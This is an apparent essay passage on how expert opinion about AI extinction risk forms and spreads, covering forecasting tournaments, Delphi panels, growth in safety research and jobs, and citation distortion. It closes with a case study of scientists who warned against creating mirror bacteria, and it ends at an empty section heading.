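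The evidence about whom they did trust is better. For both groups in the debate, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk by 2030. The institute thinks peers' views mattered mostly because a trusted colleague who changes her mind has probably learned something, and less because people want to fit in, but it has not been able to separate the two. Either way, a sceptic may be moved less by a warning from someone already known to be worried than by a fellow sceptic's change of mind.

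Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues favour a different explanation, confirmation bias. They argue that perfectly rational forecasters would have changed their estimates after sharing evidence for four months, but people who look for evidence to confirm what they already think might not, especially when their forecasts can't be checked until 2100. If so, the forecasters most concerned about AI risk should make extreme long-range forecasts and more moderate ones for the next few years, and they did. Karger and colleagues also found that these forecasters overestimated how worried the others were about the long run.

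That pattern fits stubbornness, but it could also come from a belief that AI progress will speed up. As Karger himself says, a flat line and an exponential curve look much the same at the beginning, so someone who expects exponential progress should give ordinary forecasts for 2025 and alarming ones for 2100. A cleaner test would vary how soon forecasters expect to learn whether they were wrong. If the same forecasters were more willing to revise an estimate when a result was due next year, given equally good new evidence, the lack of feedback would be a more convincing explanation.

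People who were good at guessing others' answers were less worried. Among AI experts in the top fifth on this measure, the median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.24%, against 3% for all AI experts. This is weak support for the sceptics, because the top fifth contained only five AI experts and because people tend to guess that others think as they do. Anyone with an unusually high estimate will therefore guess badly, whether or not the estimate is right.

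### What AI progress has settled so far

The tournament closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out. Some sceptical teams had argued that making models larger would stop improving them and that further progress would need new breakthroughs. The rapid progress since then counts against forecasts that relied on an early slowdown.

The tournament has not shown whether superforecasters or experts were right about extinction, partly because the two groups' short-term forecasts were often alike. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers, covering AI benchmarks, renewable energy, carbon capture and weapons. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did about equally well on these questions overall. This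 result gives neither group much reason to defer to the other.

Faster progress in AI would not necessarily bring the groups together either. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence, meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the economy as much, arrives by 2070. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 rose from about 0.2% to 1%, and among the AI experts it rose from 2% to 6%. Even with that assumption, the superforecasters' median was lower than the experts' median without it.

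In the 2023 debate, the sceptics and the concerned group gave almost the same chance, 90% and 88%, that AI would outperform humans in nearly all economically important thinking by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Over the next thousand years, the two groups gave similar chances, 40% and 30%, to a wider set of very bad outcomes that included large falls in population or well-being. Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing. Four more years of fast progress could change the minds of sceptics who expected the shift to take centuries, but it could hardly settle whether people will keep such systems under control once they have them.

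Superforecasters and experts disagreed less about funding than their risk estimates suggest. When the tournament's organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce different risks, both groups gave AI the largest share. Several sceptics in the later debate said that even a 1% risk was far too high. Rodriguez and Harris report that Karger wondered whether he should have been asking about policies all along.

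### The Delphi method

In the tournament and the debate, people knew which side they were on, and some may have been defending it. The Delphi method tries to remove the influence of sides and personalities by keeping answers anonymous. A panel of experts answers the same questions over several rounds. Between rounds, the experts see each other's ratings and reasons and can change their own.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran a three-round Delphi study of 272 AI experts in late 2025 and published it in June 2026 as *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts rated how likely each of 24 kinds of risk, from false information to AI systems with dangerous capabilities, was to cause harm of different sizes over the next five years. They gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophe if organisations and governments carry on as they are, and gave dangerous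 capabilities 21.5%. If people take practical steps to reduce the risks, the experts still put five above 10%.

A person could accept both these figures and the tournament's, which look far less alarming, because the two panels were estimating different things. A catastrophe here could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to something like democracy. In the tournament it meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity, and the AI experts gave that a 12% chance by 2100.

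To see how the experts affected one another, readers would need to know how far each person's ratings moved between rounds and how much the spread of answers shrank. Neither figure is in the study's abstract or executive summary, but all of its data are public on the Open Science Framework, a website where researchers share their materials. Anyone looking for the answer there would need to follow the same people from round to round, because dropouts alone could narrow the spread.

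Anonymity should matter most to people with something to lose. On a Delphi panel, a laboratory head's estimate of 10% is one of 272 ratings, and her staff can say 1% without her finding out. Many panel members are publicly named as the study's co-authors, but their individual answers are not public. The drawback is that if one expert has seen worrying results inside a company, the others can't give her answer extra weight unless she explains what she knows, which she may not be free to do.

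The written reasons let the other experts check an argument without knowing whose it is, and they help the panel catch misunderstandings. Suppose one expert gives a risk 2% because she is thinking only of deaths, and another gives it 30% because he is thinking of financial losses. When she reads his explanation, she notices that losses count too and raises her estimate to 25%. The panel's answer is now more meaningful because both experts are estimating the same thing, but their closer agreement doesn't reflect anything new they have learned about AI.

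Experts can also converge without giving each other reasons. Suppose five people put a risk at 1, 2, 5, 12 and 40%, an average of 12%. If each sees the average and moves halfway towards it, their estimates become 6.5, 7, 8.5, 12 and 26%. The spread has halved and the average is still 12%. Nobody has contributed a new fact, but a reader who saw only the second round would think the experts had grown surer of their answer. Hiding the experts' names does not prevent this, because they are responding to the average itself.

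The tournament gives a real case in which the spread of estimates is a poor guide to whether people learned. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that, by the end of the tournament, the standard deviation of people's dates for the arrival of advanced AI had fallen by 38% among superforecasters and risen by 35% among experts. The superforecasters may have copied one another, and a few experts who came to doubt that such AI would arrive this century could have widened the experts' spread by themselves.

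A Delphi panel could learn more about why its members converge by splitting them at random after the first round. One half would see only the others' reasons, and the other half only their ratings. If the people who saw only ratings converged just as much, most of the agreement would probably be social proof. If those who read the reasons changed their ratings more, and could say which reason had moved them, that would be better evidence that they had learned something. A persuasive reason can still be wrong, so it would help to include some questions whose answers will be known within a year.

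## Whether research topics, citations and jobs followed the AI warnings

Lists of papers and staff might be more convincing evidence than survey answers of whether the 2023 warnings influenced the field, because changing subject or employer takes far more effort than changing a risk estimate. Safety research grew very fast after 2023, but it is much harder to show that the warnings contributed to that growth.

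### How much safety research has grown

*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 at ten conferences, seven on machine learning or language and three on AI ethics. It defined safety research as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. It counted work on bias, discrimination and privacy as ethics, and put work on making narrower systems reliable in a separate category.

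| Year | Safety papers | Share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | 0.5% |
| 2021 and 2022 together | 126 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 160 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 580 | 4.0% |
| 2025 | 1,282 | 6.4% |

A separate count, covering only the machine-learning conferences ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, gives similar shares. It continues into 2026, when 8.3% of the papers at ICLR and ICML were about safety.

In Silva's figures, the share grew by about 45% a year between 2020 and 2023. At that rate it would have reached 2.2% in 2024, or about 310 papers. The actual number was 580, so growth sped up in 2024, the year after the letters. There was little sign of this in 2023 itself. The three-conference count found 101 safety papers that year, compared with about 91 expected from the trend since 2019, and chance could easily produce that difference.

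We would expect a delay even if the letters had a large effect. Researchers submitted their papers for ICLR 2023 in September 2022 and for ICML 2023 in January 2023, before either letter. The NeurIPS deadline fell in mid-May, between the two. 2024 was therefore the first year in which everyone submitting to these three conferences could have read both letters beforehand. But by then they had also had time to experiment with ChatGPT and GPT-4, so we can't tell from the timing whether the warnings or the technology caused any change.

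A broader definition of safety gives a less dramatic result. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, counts almost anything related to AI safety or security, including algorithmic fairness and explainable machine learning. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 such articles between 2018 and 2023. Annual output grew by 312% over that period, with an especially big jump in 2023. But the previous edition, *The state of global AI safety research*, found growth of 315% between 2017 and 2022, and safety made up about 2% of AI research in both editions. Up to 2023, safety research in this broad sense was therefore growing about as fast as the rest of AI research.

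Growth was also slowest in the United States, where many of the best-known signatories work. ETO's *AI safety* page shows that the number of articles with American authors grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 119% for Britain, 365% for China and 1,481% for India. This is weak evidence against an effect of the letters, because Chinese research has also been growing faster than American research in other parts of AI. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* found that research on self-driving vehicles and other autonomous systems grew by 268% in China and 28% in the United States.

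### Language models as a rival explanation

The same ETO update reports that the number of articles published each year on large language models grew by 886% between 2019 and 2024. Much of the research Silva counts as safety research is on these models. Silva classes an attack that makes an image classifier misread a photograph as reliability research, but an attack that makes a chatbot give forbidden instructions as safety research. A security researcher who published the first kind of attack in 2021 and the second in 2024 would add to the growth in safety papers, even if she changed only the system she attacks.

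The subjects of the papers also fit this explanation better than they fit a growing fear of extinction. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, accounts for 35% of Silva's safety papers. Red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its weaknesses, accounts for 19%, and alignment training for 18%. All three help companies build better products. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers dealt mainly with controlling untrusted AI, deception by AI, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. The share was higher in the three-conference count, but still only 4% (about 100 of 2,328 papers).

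These figures miss some of the work closest to the warnings, since companies and non-profits often publish it as reports or blog posts. Fear of extinction can also lead a researcher to study interpretability, even if her abstracts never mention it. The conference papers show that the rapid growth was mostly in subjects that people had other reasons to study, but they can't show that few researchers were worried.

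Most of the growth came from outside the established safety community. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers in the three-conference count had a link to a known safety organisation or funder. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers with available full text did. The letters may have persuaded mainstream researchers, but the same pattern would appear if those researchers had followed the rest of the field into language models. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found that AI research topics generally rise and fall abruptly, so a jump in 2024 does not need a special cause.

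Critics of the letters feared that talk of extinction would distract from present harms. Silva's results partly support them, since safety papers overtook ethics papers in 2025 and only 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups. But the number of ethics papers also rose, from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, and their share of all papers stayed between 5% and 7% over that period.

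An analyst could estimate the letters' effect by comparing researchers who had recently co-authored work with a signatory to researchers in the same subfield who had not. Both groups saw the same advances in AI. If the first group moved into safety more often than the second after May 2023, but not before, that would suggest that the warning or the conversations around it contributed.

### Jobs and new organisations

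*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates that the number of people working full-time on AI safety grew from about 400 in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025. Technical staff rose from 300 to 600, and staff in policy, advocacy and other non-technical work rose from 100 to 500. The count covers organisations known for safety work, so it leaves out many academics. Readers pointed out that it also includes people at broader institutes who mostly work on other things.

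A 2022 model from the same series of estimates, made before the letters, predicted 484 technical staff for 2025. The 2025 list has 620, or 28% more, but some of the difference probably comes from a more thorough search for organisations, and one organisation, Apart Research, is listed twice. The excess is too small and uncertain to attribute to the warnings.

The founding dates on the two lists (with Apart counted once) are more informative:

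| Year founded | Technical groups | Policy, advocacy and other groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9 | 2 |
| 2022 | 14 | 4 |
| 2023 | 10 | 7 |
| 2024 | 15 | 11 |

New technical groups appeared at about the same rate before and after the letters. The number of new policy and advocacy groups rose each year, and several of the largest were government bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office. If the warnings created jobs, they may have done so mainly by persuading politicians, as some of the signatories had hoped. The lists of groups date from September 2025 and probably miss some that had already closed, so the counts for earlier years may be slightly too low.

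None of these hiring figures can be tied to a particular statement. An organisation may hire because a donor approved a grant two years earlier. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which catalogues 323 events in the field between 2005 and June 2026, finds that money and research attention rarely arrive together, and that one tends to follow the other by years. The link between a warning and a job is clearest when the person who gave the warning also did the hiring. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that researches safer designs for AI, and it appears on the 2025 list with ten technical staff. This shows that Bengio himself changed direction, but his recruits may have been worried about AI for years.

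### What people say brought them in

Researchers could ask new entrants in a survey whether a senior researcher's warning influenced them, and how much it mattered compared with funding, a course, a friend or seeing what new models could do. The available evidence doesn't include that comparison.

*New talent is coming to AI safety. What happens next?* comes closest to addressing whether jobs followed the warnings. It draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven people who run organisations or recruit for them. The career changers said they were concerned about catastrophe, wanted to use their experience on something important, and felt a responsibility that had grown with parenthood or with working close to the technology. Five interviewees thought public discussion of AI risk was reaching people far outside the existing community. They also mentioned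 that recent upheaval in government, charities and large technology companies had put experienced people back on the job market.

That public discussion included the warnings of 2023 and 2025, but also news reports, films and arguments with relatives. Most of the career changers interviewed had responded to an earlier article about careers in AI safety, so people who worried briefly after hearing Hinton but stayed in their jobs were unlikely to be included.

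MATS, a fellowship that trains people for AI safety research, received 123 responses to a 2025 survey of its alumni. Asked how the programme had helped them, 32 named research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. These answers explain how people get on in the field, but not why they entered it. The fellowship does ask applicants about their motivation, and about 2,200 people applied for the summer of 2026. Their answers would be worth analysing, although applicants competing for about 120 places have good reason to write what selectors want to read.

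Even direct persuasion seems to change people's work less often than their opinions, since only 15% of the researchers who replied to Gates's follow-up reported doing something new. Readers get much less from an open letter than from an hour of conversation. A good survey of entrants would ask what they would be working on now if they had never heard any of the warnings, for the reasons Graham and Coppock give. It would ask the same kind of question about funding and ChatGPT.

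### How repeated citation can strengthen a claim

Warnings can also influence researchers through the papers that cite them. The neurologist Steven Greenberg showed how citation can mislead a field in his 2009 study *How Citation Distortions Create Unfounded Authority*. He traced the claim that beta amyloid, a protein best known from Alzheimer's disease, forms in and damages the muscles of patients with a wasting disease called inclusion body myositis. His map of the claim covered 242 papers and 675 citations between them.

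The experimental evidence was mixed, but later papers rarely reflected this. Among the early experimental papers, four that supported the claim received 94% of the citations, and six that weakened or contradicted it received the other 6%. Many later papers had no data on the question and only cited earlier papers, including reviews. Some authors presented a source's hypothesis as fact. A newcomer could therefore find dozens of papers in agreement, although nearly all of them relied on the same few experiments.

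The same check could be applied to how Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) use the AI warnings in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and propose a treaty, led by the United States and China, that would cap the computing power used to train AI. They write that there is "a broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from misaligned AI is a significant threat that should be addressed. In support, they cite the 2023 extinction statement, Bengio's estimate of 20% and the finding that 38% of AI authors in the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave an "extremely bad" outcome at least a 10% chance. They then add alarming remarks by the heads of three AI companies.

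Bengio and two of the three company heads, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, also signed the extinction statement, so their support for the claim is counted twice. Only the survey sampled the field, and 62% of its respondents put the chance below 10%. Scher and colleagues cite the 38% who put it at 10% or higher but do not mention that this share was down from 48% the year before.

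Still, the claim is milder than the quotations around it, and there is better evidence for it. In the same AI Impacts survey, 70% of respondents wanted society to give safety research more priority. In Severin Field's survey, 78% of experts agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Most experts do seem to take the threat seriously, though fewer than half seem to think it likely.

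The proposal's treatment of one number is closer to what Greenberg found. Scher and colleagues first write that "many" experts think there is around a 10% chance of extinction. They then ask what governments should do even if the chance were "only" 10%, and a later section opens by calling a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. Their argument doesn't depend on the exact figure, since they would want a halt at 5% too. But a reader who remembers only the later section could think 10% is an established estimate and cite the proposal for it. The survey medians were 5% for most versions of the question and 10% for one.

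The case differs from Greenberg's in other respects. Scher and colleagues cite the statement and the survey directly, so anyone can check them in a few minutes. A single proposal also can't show how the wider literature uses these sources. That would require collecting the papers that cite the extinction statement or the surveys, recording what each paper claims based on them, and checking how often the lower estimates appear beside the higher ones.

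A simple count of citations would not show whether researchers agreed with the warnings, because critics cite them too. Silva, for example, quotes Hinton's remark that digital intelligence replacing people is a more serious threat than bias and discrimination, and treats it as evidence that the safety field neglects racial harm. A database would record this as one more citation of Hinton, although Silva's paper argues against his priorities.

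### Do worried people join, or do members become worried?

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 people who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The lowest answer, 5%, equalled the median among AI authors in the AI Impacts surveys. The summit's question covered every cause of extinction, while the surveys covered only AI, but that difference is unlikely to explain a fivefold gap between the medians.

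Safety researchers could give higher risk estimates than their field as a whole without anyone changing their mind, if people who already see more risk are more likely to take safety jobs. Suppose 900 researchers in a field of 1,000 put the risk at 5% and the other 100 put it at 25%. If 1% of the first group and 20% of the second go into safety work, 20 of the 29 safety researchers will put the risk at 25%. The median estimate will then be 25% among safety researchers and 5% in the whole field. But the medians would be the same if 29 people who all said 5% took safety jobs because the work was interesting, then came to say 25% after two years among worried colleagues.

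There is evidence for both. Most of the audience at Harvard was already alarmed before Soares spoke, and the career changers described concern as a reason for entering the field. Employers add to the sorting. Five of the people interviewed about hiring said that questions meant to test applicants' values instead tested their familiarity with the community, such as which events they had attended and whether they knew its vocabulary. People with high risk estimates are more likely to have attended those events.

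*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* argues that the AI safety community sustains itself because how it recruits people and how it produces knowledge reinforce each other, for example through web forums and career advice. A newcomer who gets her reading list, job and friends from the same community will hear few objections to its views from people she trusts.

One critic of the summit complained that its organisers had invited people who already shared a set of ideas, given them memos by prominent members of the group, polled them, and then presented the result as what the field's leaders think. He objected mainly to the finding that 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more effort on preventing people from using AI to seize power, which several popular memos had recommended. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and had thought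 about these questions for much longer.

MATS could help separate the two explanations. Its mentors rank their applicants, make offers to the top ones and put others on a waiting list. The last applicants to get places and the first to miss out are probably much alike, including in how worried they are. MATS could ask both groups for a risk estimate when they apply and again two years later. If the estimates of those who got in rose more, the community would be the likely cause. If both groups' estimates changed by about the same amount, sorting would explain more of the gap. The alumni survey can't make this comparison because it covers only people who got in.

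### What speaking out can cost

Some researchers may share a concern but keep quiet because they fear for their jobs. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press report *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

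The three dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the company's communications about the firings had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Without the investigation's findings, outsiders can't tell which account is right, but other employees could become more careful even without knowing. If they do, fewer of them will voice concerns in public, and colleagues elsewhere could wrongly take their silence to mean they aren't worried.

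People who warn about present harms have faced similar disputes. Silva writes that Google fired Timnit Gebru because of her 2021 paper on the dangers of language models, but Google said she had resigned.

Such cases get attention because somebody lost a job, so they are poor evidence of how often warnings harm careers. Hundreds of people signed the extinction statement, and many of them kept senior posts at universities and AI companies. But they may have signed because their positions were secure, and a junior researcher who expected trouble would not have signed.

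The closest thing to systematic evidence is about safety research rather than warnings. ETO found that safety articles from 2018 to 2023 had an average of 28 citations, against 16 for AI articles in general, so working on safety in ETO's broad sense does not seem to make research less visible. These figures don't show what happens to a researcher who publishes on computer vision and then tells a newspaper that her field could kill everyone. To measure the effect on her career, we would need to compare, over several years, the promotions, grants and pay of researchers who signed warnings with those of colleagues of similar rank who were asked to sign and declined.

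## Mirror bacteria: a warning that stopped a line of research

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned their colleagues not to create mirror bacteria, which several of them had once hoped to create themselves. They believe that nobody is now trying to do so, whereas AI research kept growing after the warnings of 2023. Some of them had also written about their earlier ambitions, so there is better evidence that they changed their minds than there is for most people who signed the AI letters.

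### What mirror bacteria would be

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things almost always use the same form of each, such as left-handed amino acids in proteins and right-handed DNA. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would have the opposite handedness. Immune systems largely recognise microbes by the shapes of their molecules, and a receptor that fits a normal molecule may not fit its mirror image. People, animals and plants might therefore fail to detect an infection in time to stop it. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate who co-chaired the group behind the warning, predicted in Harvard Magazine's *The Dangers of Mirror Life* (2025) that mirror bacteria would "either completely or almost completely escape immune surveillance". The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect them, and some of the organisms that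 eat bacteria might not be able to digest them.

Nobody can test this on real mirror bacteria, because none exist. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues thought, in their *Science* warning *Confronting the unprecedented risks of mirror life*, that scientists were probably at least a decade away from being able to make them.

### An early warning and a grant

In 1992, researchers in California made a protein in both its normal and its mirror form. In response, the Purdue University chemists James Brewster and Michael Laskowski pointed out in a letter to *Science* that escaped mirror life would be immune to attack from normal life. They wrote that anyone planning to make it should think about this before starting, and should expect trouble from the public, politicians and "their peers". *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* (McCarty and Moorhouse, 2024) quotes the letter at length.

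Other scientists gave early warnings about mirror bacteria little attention. A 2010 article in *WIRED* raised the danger again, but David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, told Ornes (2026) that synthetic biologists did not seriously consider it because a mirror microbe seemed so far beyond what anyone could make. Ornes's article, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, is a history of the episode in MIT Technology Review.

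In February 2019, some 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met for four days in northern Virginia to suggest exciting, high-risk projects for the National Science Foundation (NSF) to fund. They settled on mirror bacteria. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute, a pioneer of synthetic cells, recalls that everybody "thought this was cool". The participants hoped to learn how to build a cell from scratch and to use mirror microbes to make new drugs.

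Later that year the NSF funded a project called "Booting Up a Mirror Cell". McCarty and Moorhouse put the grant at $3 million, but the University of California, San Diego, announced it as $4 million (Dillon, in *Researchers ‘Handed’ $4M to Boot-Up Mirror Cell Synthesis*). The lower figure seems to leave out a companion award to Yale, which Neurotree's *Farren Isaacs* lists. The grants database Grantome lists San Diego's award at $2,814,014. According to Particle News' *scientists renew push to ban mirror life research after new warning*, the two awards came to nearly $4 million, so Yale's was probably a little under $1.2 million.

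The researchers promised to assess the "risks and rewards" of mirror life and recruited a sociologist to lead a bioethics panel. But Glass recalls that nobody at the 2019 workshop specialised in immunology or infectious disease. Chemists and biologists also didn't know how far each other's work had advanced. The participants apparently missed the danger because they lacked the knowledge to see it, not because they had weighed it and found it small, so the right specialist might change their minds quickly.

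### Persuasion in private

Open Philanthropy, which later funded the 2023 debate between AI sceptics and concerned experts, had been studying catastrophic biological risks since about 2016. In 2019, the year of the NSF grant, it began funding Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to work on biosecurity, including the risks of mirror life. Esvelt grew more worried as he read. In February 2022 he described his concerns to Relman over dinner near Washington, hoping to hear that he had missed something. Relman was troubled too, and put the argument to ecologists, immunologists and other microbiologists, also hoping that somebody would find a mistake. Nobody did. He told Ornes that "something about it was new to every person".

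Relman and Szostak then worked with a larger group that included Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, a researcher on the NSF project. Between late 2023 and early 2024, the group asked experts to refute the claim that mirror cells would threaten humanity's existence. Glass heard the argument in early 2024, when Relman and a structural biologist from Open Philanthropy visited him. His first thought was "This can't be real", but he felt increasingly ill as they worked through the objections.

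Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, initially saw no reason for concern, because mammals can make antibodies against any shape. Then he looked more closely at how the immune system detects an invader, which it must do before it can make antibodies. The cells that do this use receptors and proteins that have a handedness, so a mirror bacterium might never trigger an antibody response.

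The group wrote the *Science* article and a 299-page technical report in the second half of 2024. Before publishing them on 12 December, members briefed the White House, the NSF, the United Nations and several other governments and funders. Adamala and colleagues write that most of the signatories were "initially skeptical" that mirror bacteria could pose major risks, but they had changed their minds before publication. The public warning recorded this change and spread the argument to people who had not taken part. In a survey of the field taken just before and just after publication, these 38 people would have appeared to have been worried all along.

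Their accounts of changing their minds rely on memory, but older records of what they wanted support some of these accounts, as with Bengio's 2018 interview. The San Diego announcement names five researchers on the mirror-cell project, and four of them (Adamala, Neal Devaraj, Farren Isaacs and Irene Chen) signed the 2024 warning. Michael Kay of the University of Utah also signed, although his laboratory had described part of its work as a step towards a fully synthetic mirror organism.

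Hand's account is good evidence that the argument itself persuaded him, because he can name the step he had overlooked, and another immunologist can check that step without knowing who he is. Trust may also have mattered, since Relman consulted people he already knew. Adamala told Zadeh in *The Doomsday Organism* (2026) that her own change of mind was "very gradual" and did not happen because somebody told her to stop.

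The list of signatories doesn't show how many experts heard the argument in private and remained unconvinced. Open Philanthropy, which was already looking for catastrophic risks, also provided staff and money for the analysis. That could have influenced which questions the group asked. But Adamala and Kay had professional reasons to hope the argument was wrong, so funding alone doesn't explain well why they accepted it.

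### What changed after publication

In February 2025, scientists met at Asilomar in California to mark 50 years since the conference on recombinant DNA that followed the 1974 pause on some of that research. Participants signed an appeal for nobody to create mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. By April, 96 experts from more than 20 countries had endorsed it, according to Zadeh. The National Academies' *Mirror life* (2025), a set of slides presented that month by the scientists who wrote the warning, quotes a report in *Science* that nobody at the conference had argued that the benefits of creating mirror life outweighed the risks.

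Funders also began to rule out such work. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation said it would not pay for research leading to a mirror microorganism, and Renaissance Philanthropy explained its own refusal in a statement on 18 November 2025. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that Britain's main public research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. The Sloan Foundation also helps to fund the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, the non-profit that several of the warning's authors set up to study the risks and promote discussion of them. Sloan's refusal therefore does not show that the warning persuaded a neutral outsider.

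UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee went furthest, recommending a precautionary global moratorium. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for clear red lines. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace has convened a working group to recommend how governments could prevent the creation of mirror life. None of these steps is legally binding. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Ireland he was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not imposed a moratorium, because he considered a ban on deliberately making mirror life an uncontroversial first step.

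The evidence that the research has stopped is that the authors, according to Ireland, believe nobody is actively pursuing mirror bacteria. They know the field well, but they could easily miss a secret project. There was also little research to stop. Few researchers were working towards mirror bacteria, according to their April 2025 slides, and the San Diego award had been due to end in August 2023, before the group began its main attempt to refute the argument. The warning probably did more to prevent new projects than to close existing ones. Ireland writes that researchers have scaled back or abandoned the American, Chinese and European projects, but does not say how much of this happened before December 2024.

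Most synthetic biologists may have played no part in the change. Zadeh attended the only session about mirror life at a large synthetic biology fair in Paris in October 2025. When the chair polled the audience, about a third said they had read about the subject extensively, but most had heard the term only briefly or not at all. People who chose that session were probably more interested in the subject than the other visitors. A few dozen scientists and some funders seem to have changed the direction of research without first persuading the rest of the field.

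### The case against the warning

Andrew Ellington, a synthetic biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, puts harm from mirror organisms at about "position 382" on his list of dangers to the human race. He told Zadeh that mirror organisms would survive poorly in our world, just as people would in a mirror world, because they could not use most of the available food and would face fierce competition from organisms that could. Sebastian Oehm, who co-wrote the warning, agrees that food would be scarcer and growth slower. But some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, and he thinks bodies and the environment contain enough of them for mirror bacteria to grow. He argues that the bacteria would still multiply faster than they died because they would have few predators.

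The risk depends mainly on whether mirror bacteria would grow faster than they die. If a population grows by 10% a day and then loses 5% to predators and other causes, it will double in about 16 days. If scarce food cuts growth to 4% while losses stay at 5%, the population will shrink until it disappears. Slow growth therefore doesn't make mirror bacteria safe, but very slow growth could, and nobody knows what their growth or death rate would be.

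A presentation published by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, offers evidence that mirror bacteria would grow less and die more than the warning suggests. In one experiment, a bacterium grew far worse on mirror-image nutrients than on normal ones. The presenter called this example extreme, but thought that mirror bacteria would generally have the same problem. Some single-celled predators also swallow whatever they filter from the water, regardless of its handedness. According to the earlier technical report, such predators might matter, but scientists do not understand well how they find and kill their prey.

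The presenter accepted that there is good evidence that mirror proteins provoke a weaker immune response, but doubted that mirror bacteria would escape immune systems altogether. For example, many animals and plants make antimicrobial molecules that rely on electric charge and depend little on handedness. Other critics have noted that some sugars on the surfaces of microbes already occur in both forms, and that immune systems recognise both. Adamala and colleagues cite experiments in which mirror proteins did not reliably trigger antibodies, but a whole bacterium has many more features for an immune system to detect than a single protein does. The presenter concluded that the probability of a catastrophe was "likely much lower than has been argued", and that much more research should come before anyone considers a moratorium.

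David Perrin, a synthetic chemist at the University of British Columbia, made a narrower complaint. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reports that he found the technical report more reasoned than the *Science* article, which he thought exaggerated the danger. He wanted more discussion of how immune systems could respond and the many drugs that might help. Fady's think tank has since run computer simulations suggesting that few existing antibiotics would work against mirror bacteria, but its evidence about the immune system is less certain.

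Critics have challenged the idea that mirror life could wipe out everything, with arguments about food, predators and immunity, although Esvelt told Ornes that nobody had meaningfully challenged it. The critics' evidence is far from settling the matter. Both sides want more experiments, some of which would be fairly safe. Fady wants researchers to test how immune systems respond to mirror molecules, which would not require making a mirror organism.

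Nine months after the warning, experts who had studied it still disagreed about the danger. In September 2025 the National Academies held a two-day workshop on the subject at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund. The proceedings, *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), list many unanswered questions about whether mirror organisms could survive in nature, what would eat them and how quickly immune systems would respond. One participant said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking, and another called for research to narrow the gap between experts' risk assessments. The workshop did not try to reach a consensus.

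Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, is mainly concerned that a ban might also stop related research. For a decade his laboratory has worked towards a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, because it could help produce drugs. Adamala and others oppose making one because they think it would bring mirror life much closer. Zhu sees a fundamental gap between a tool for making molecules and a living organism, and he considers mirror life "far beyond the reach of present-day science". In *Nature*, Zhu (2025) warned against hasty bans and urged colleagues not to let anxiety cloud their judgement of what they don't know.

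Ellington has similar worries. He thinks the discussion may be 25 years early, and asks what useful discoveries acting now might prevent. He and Alexander Titus, a computational biologist who serves on a US national security commission on biotechnology, also say the effort would be better spent on existing threats. Critics of the AI letters made the same argument in 2023. But these biologists are mostly defending related research and other priorities, not a plan to make mirror bacteria.

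### Why conduct changed so quickly

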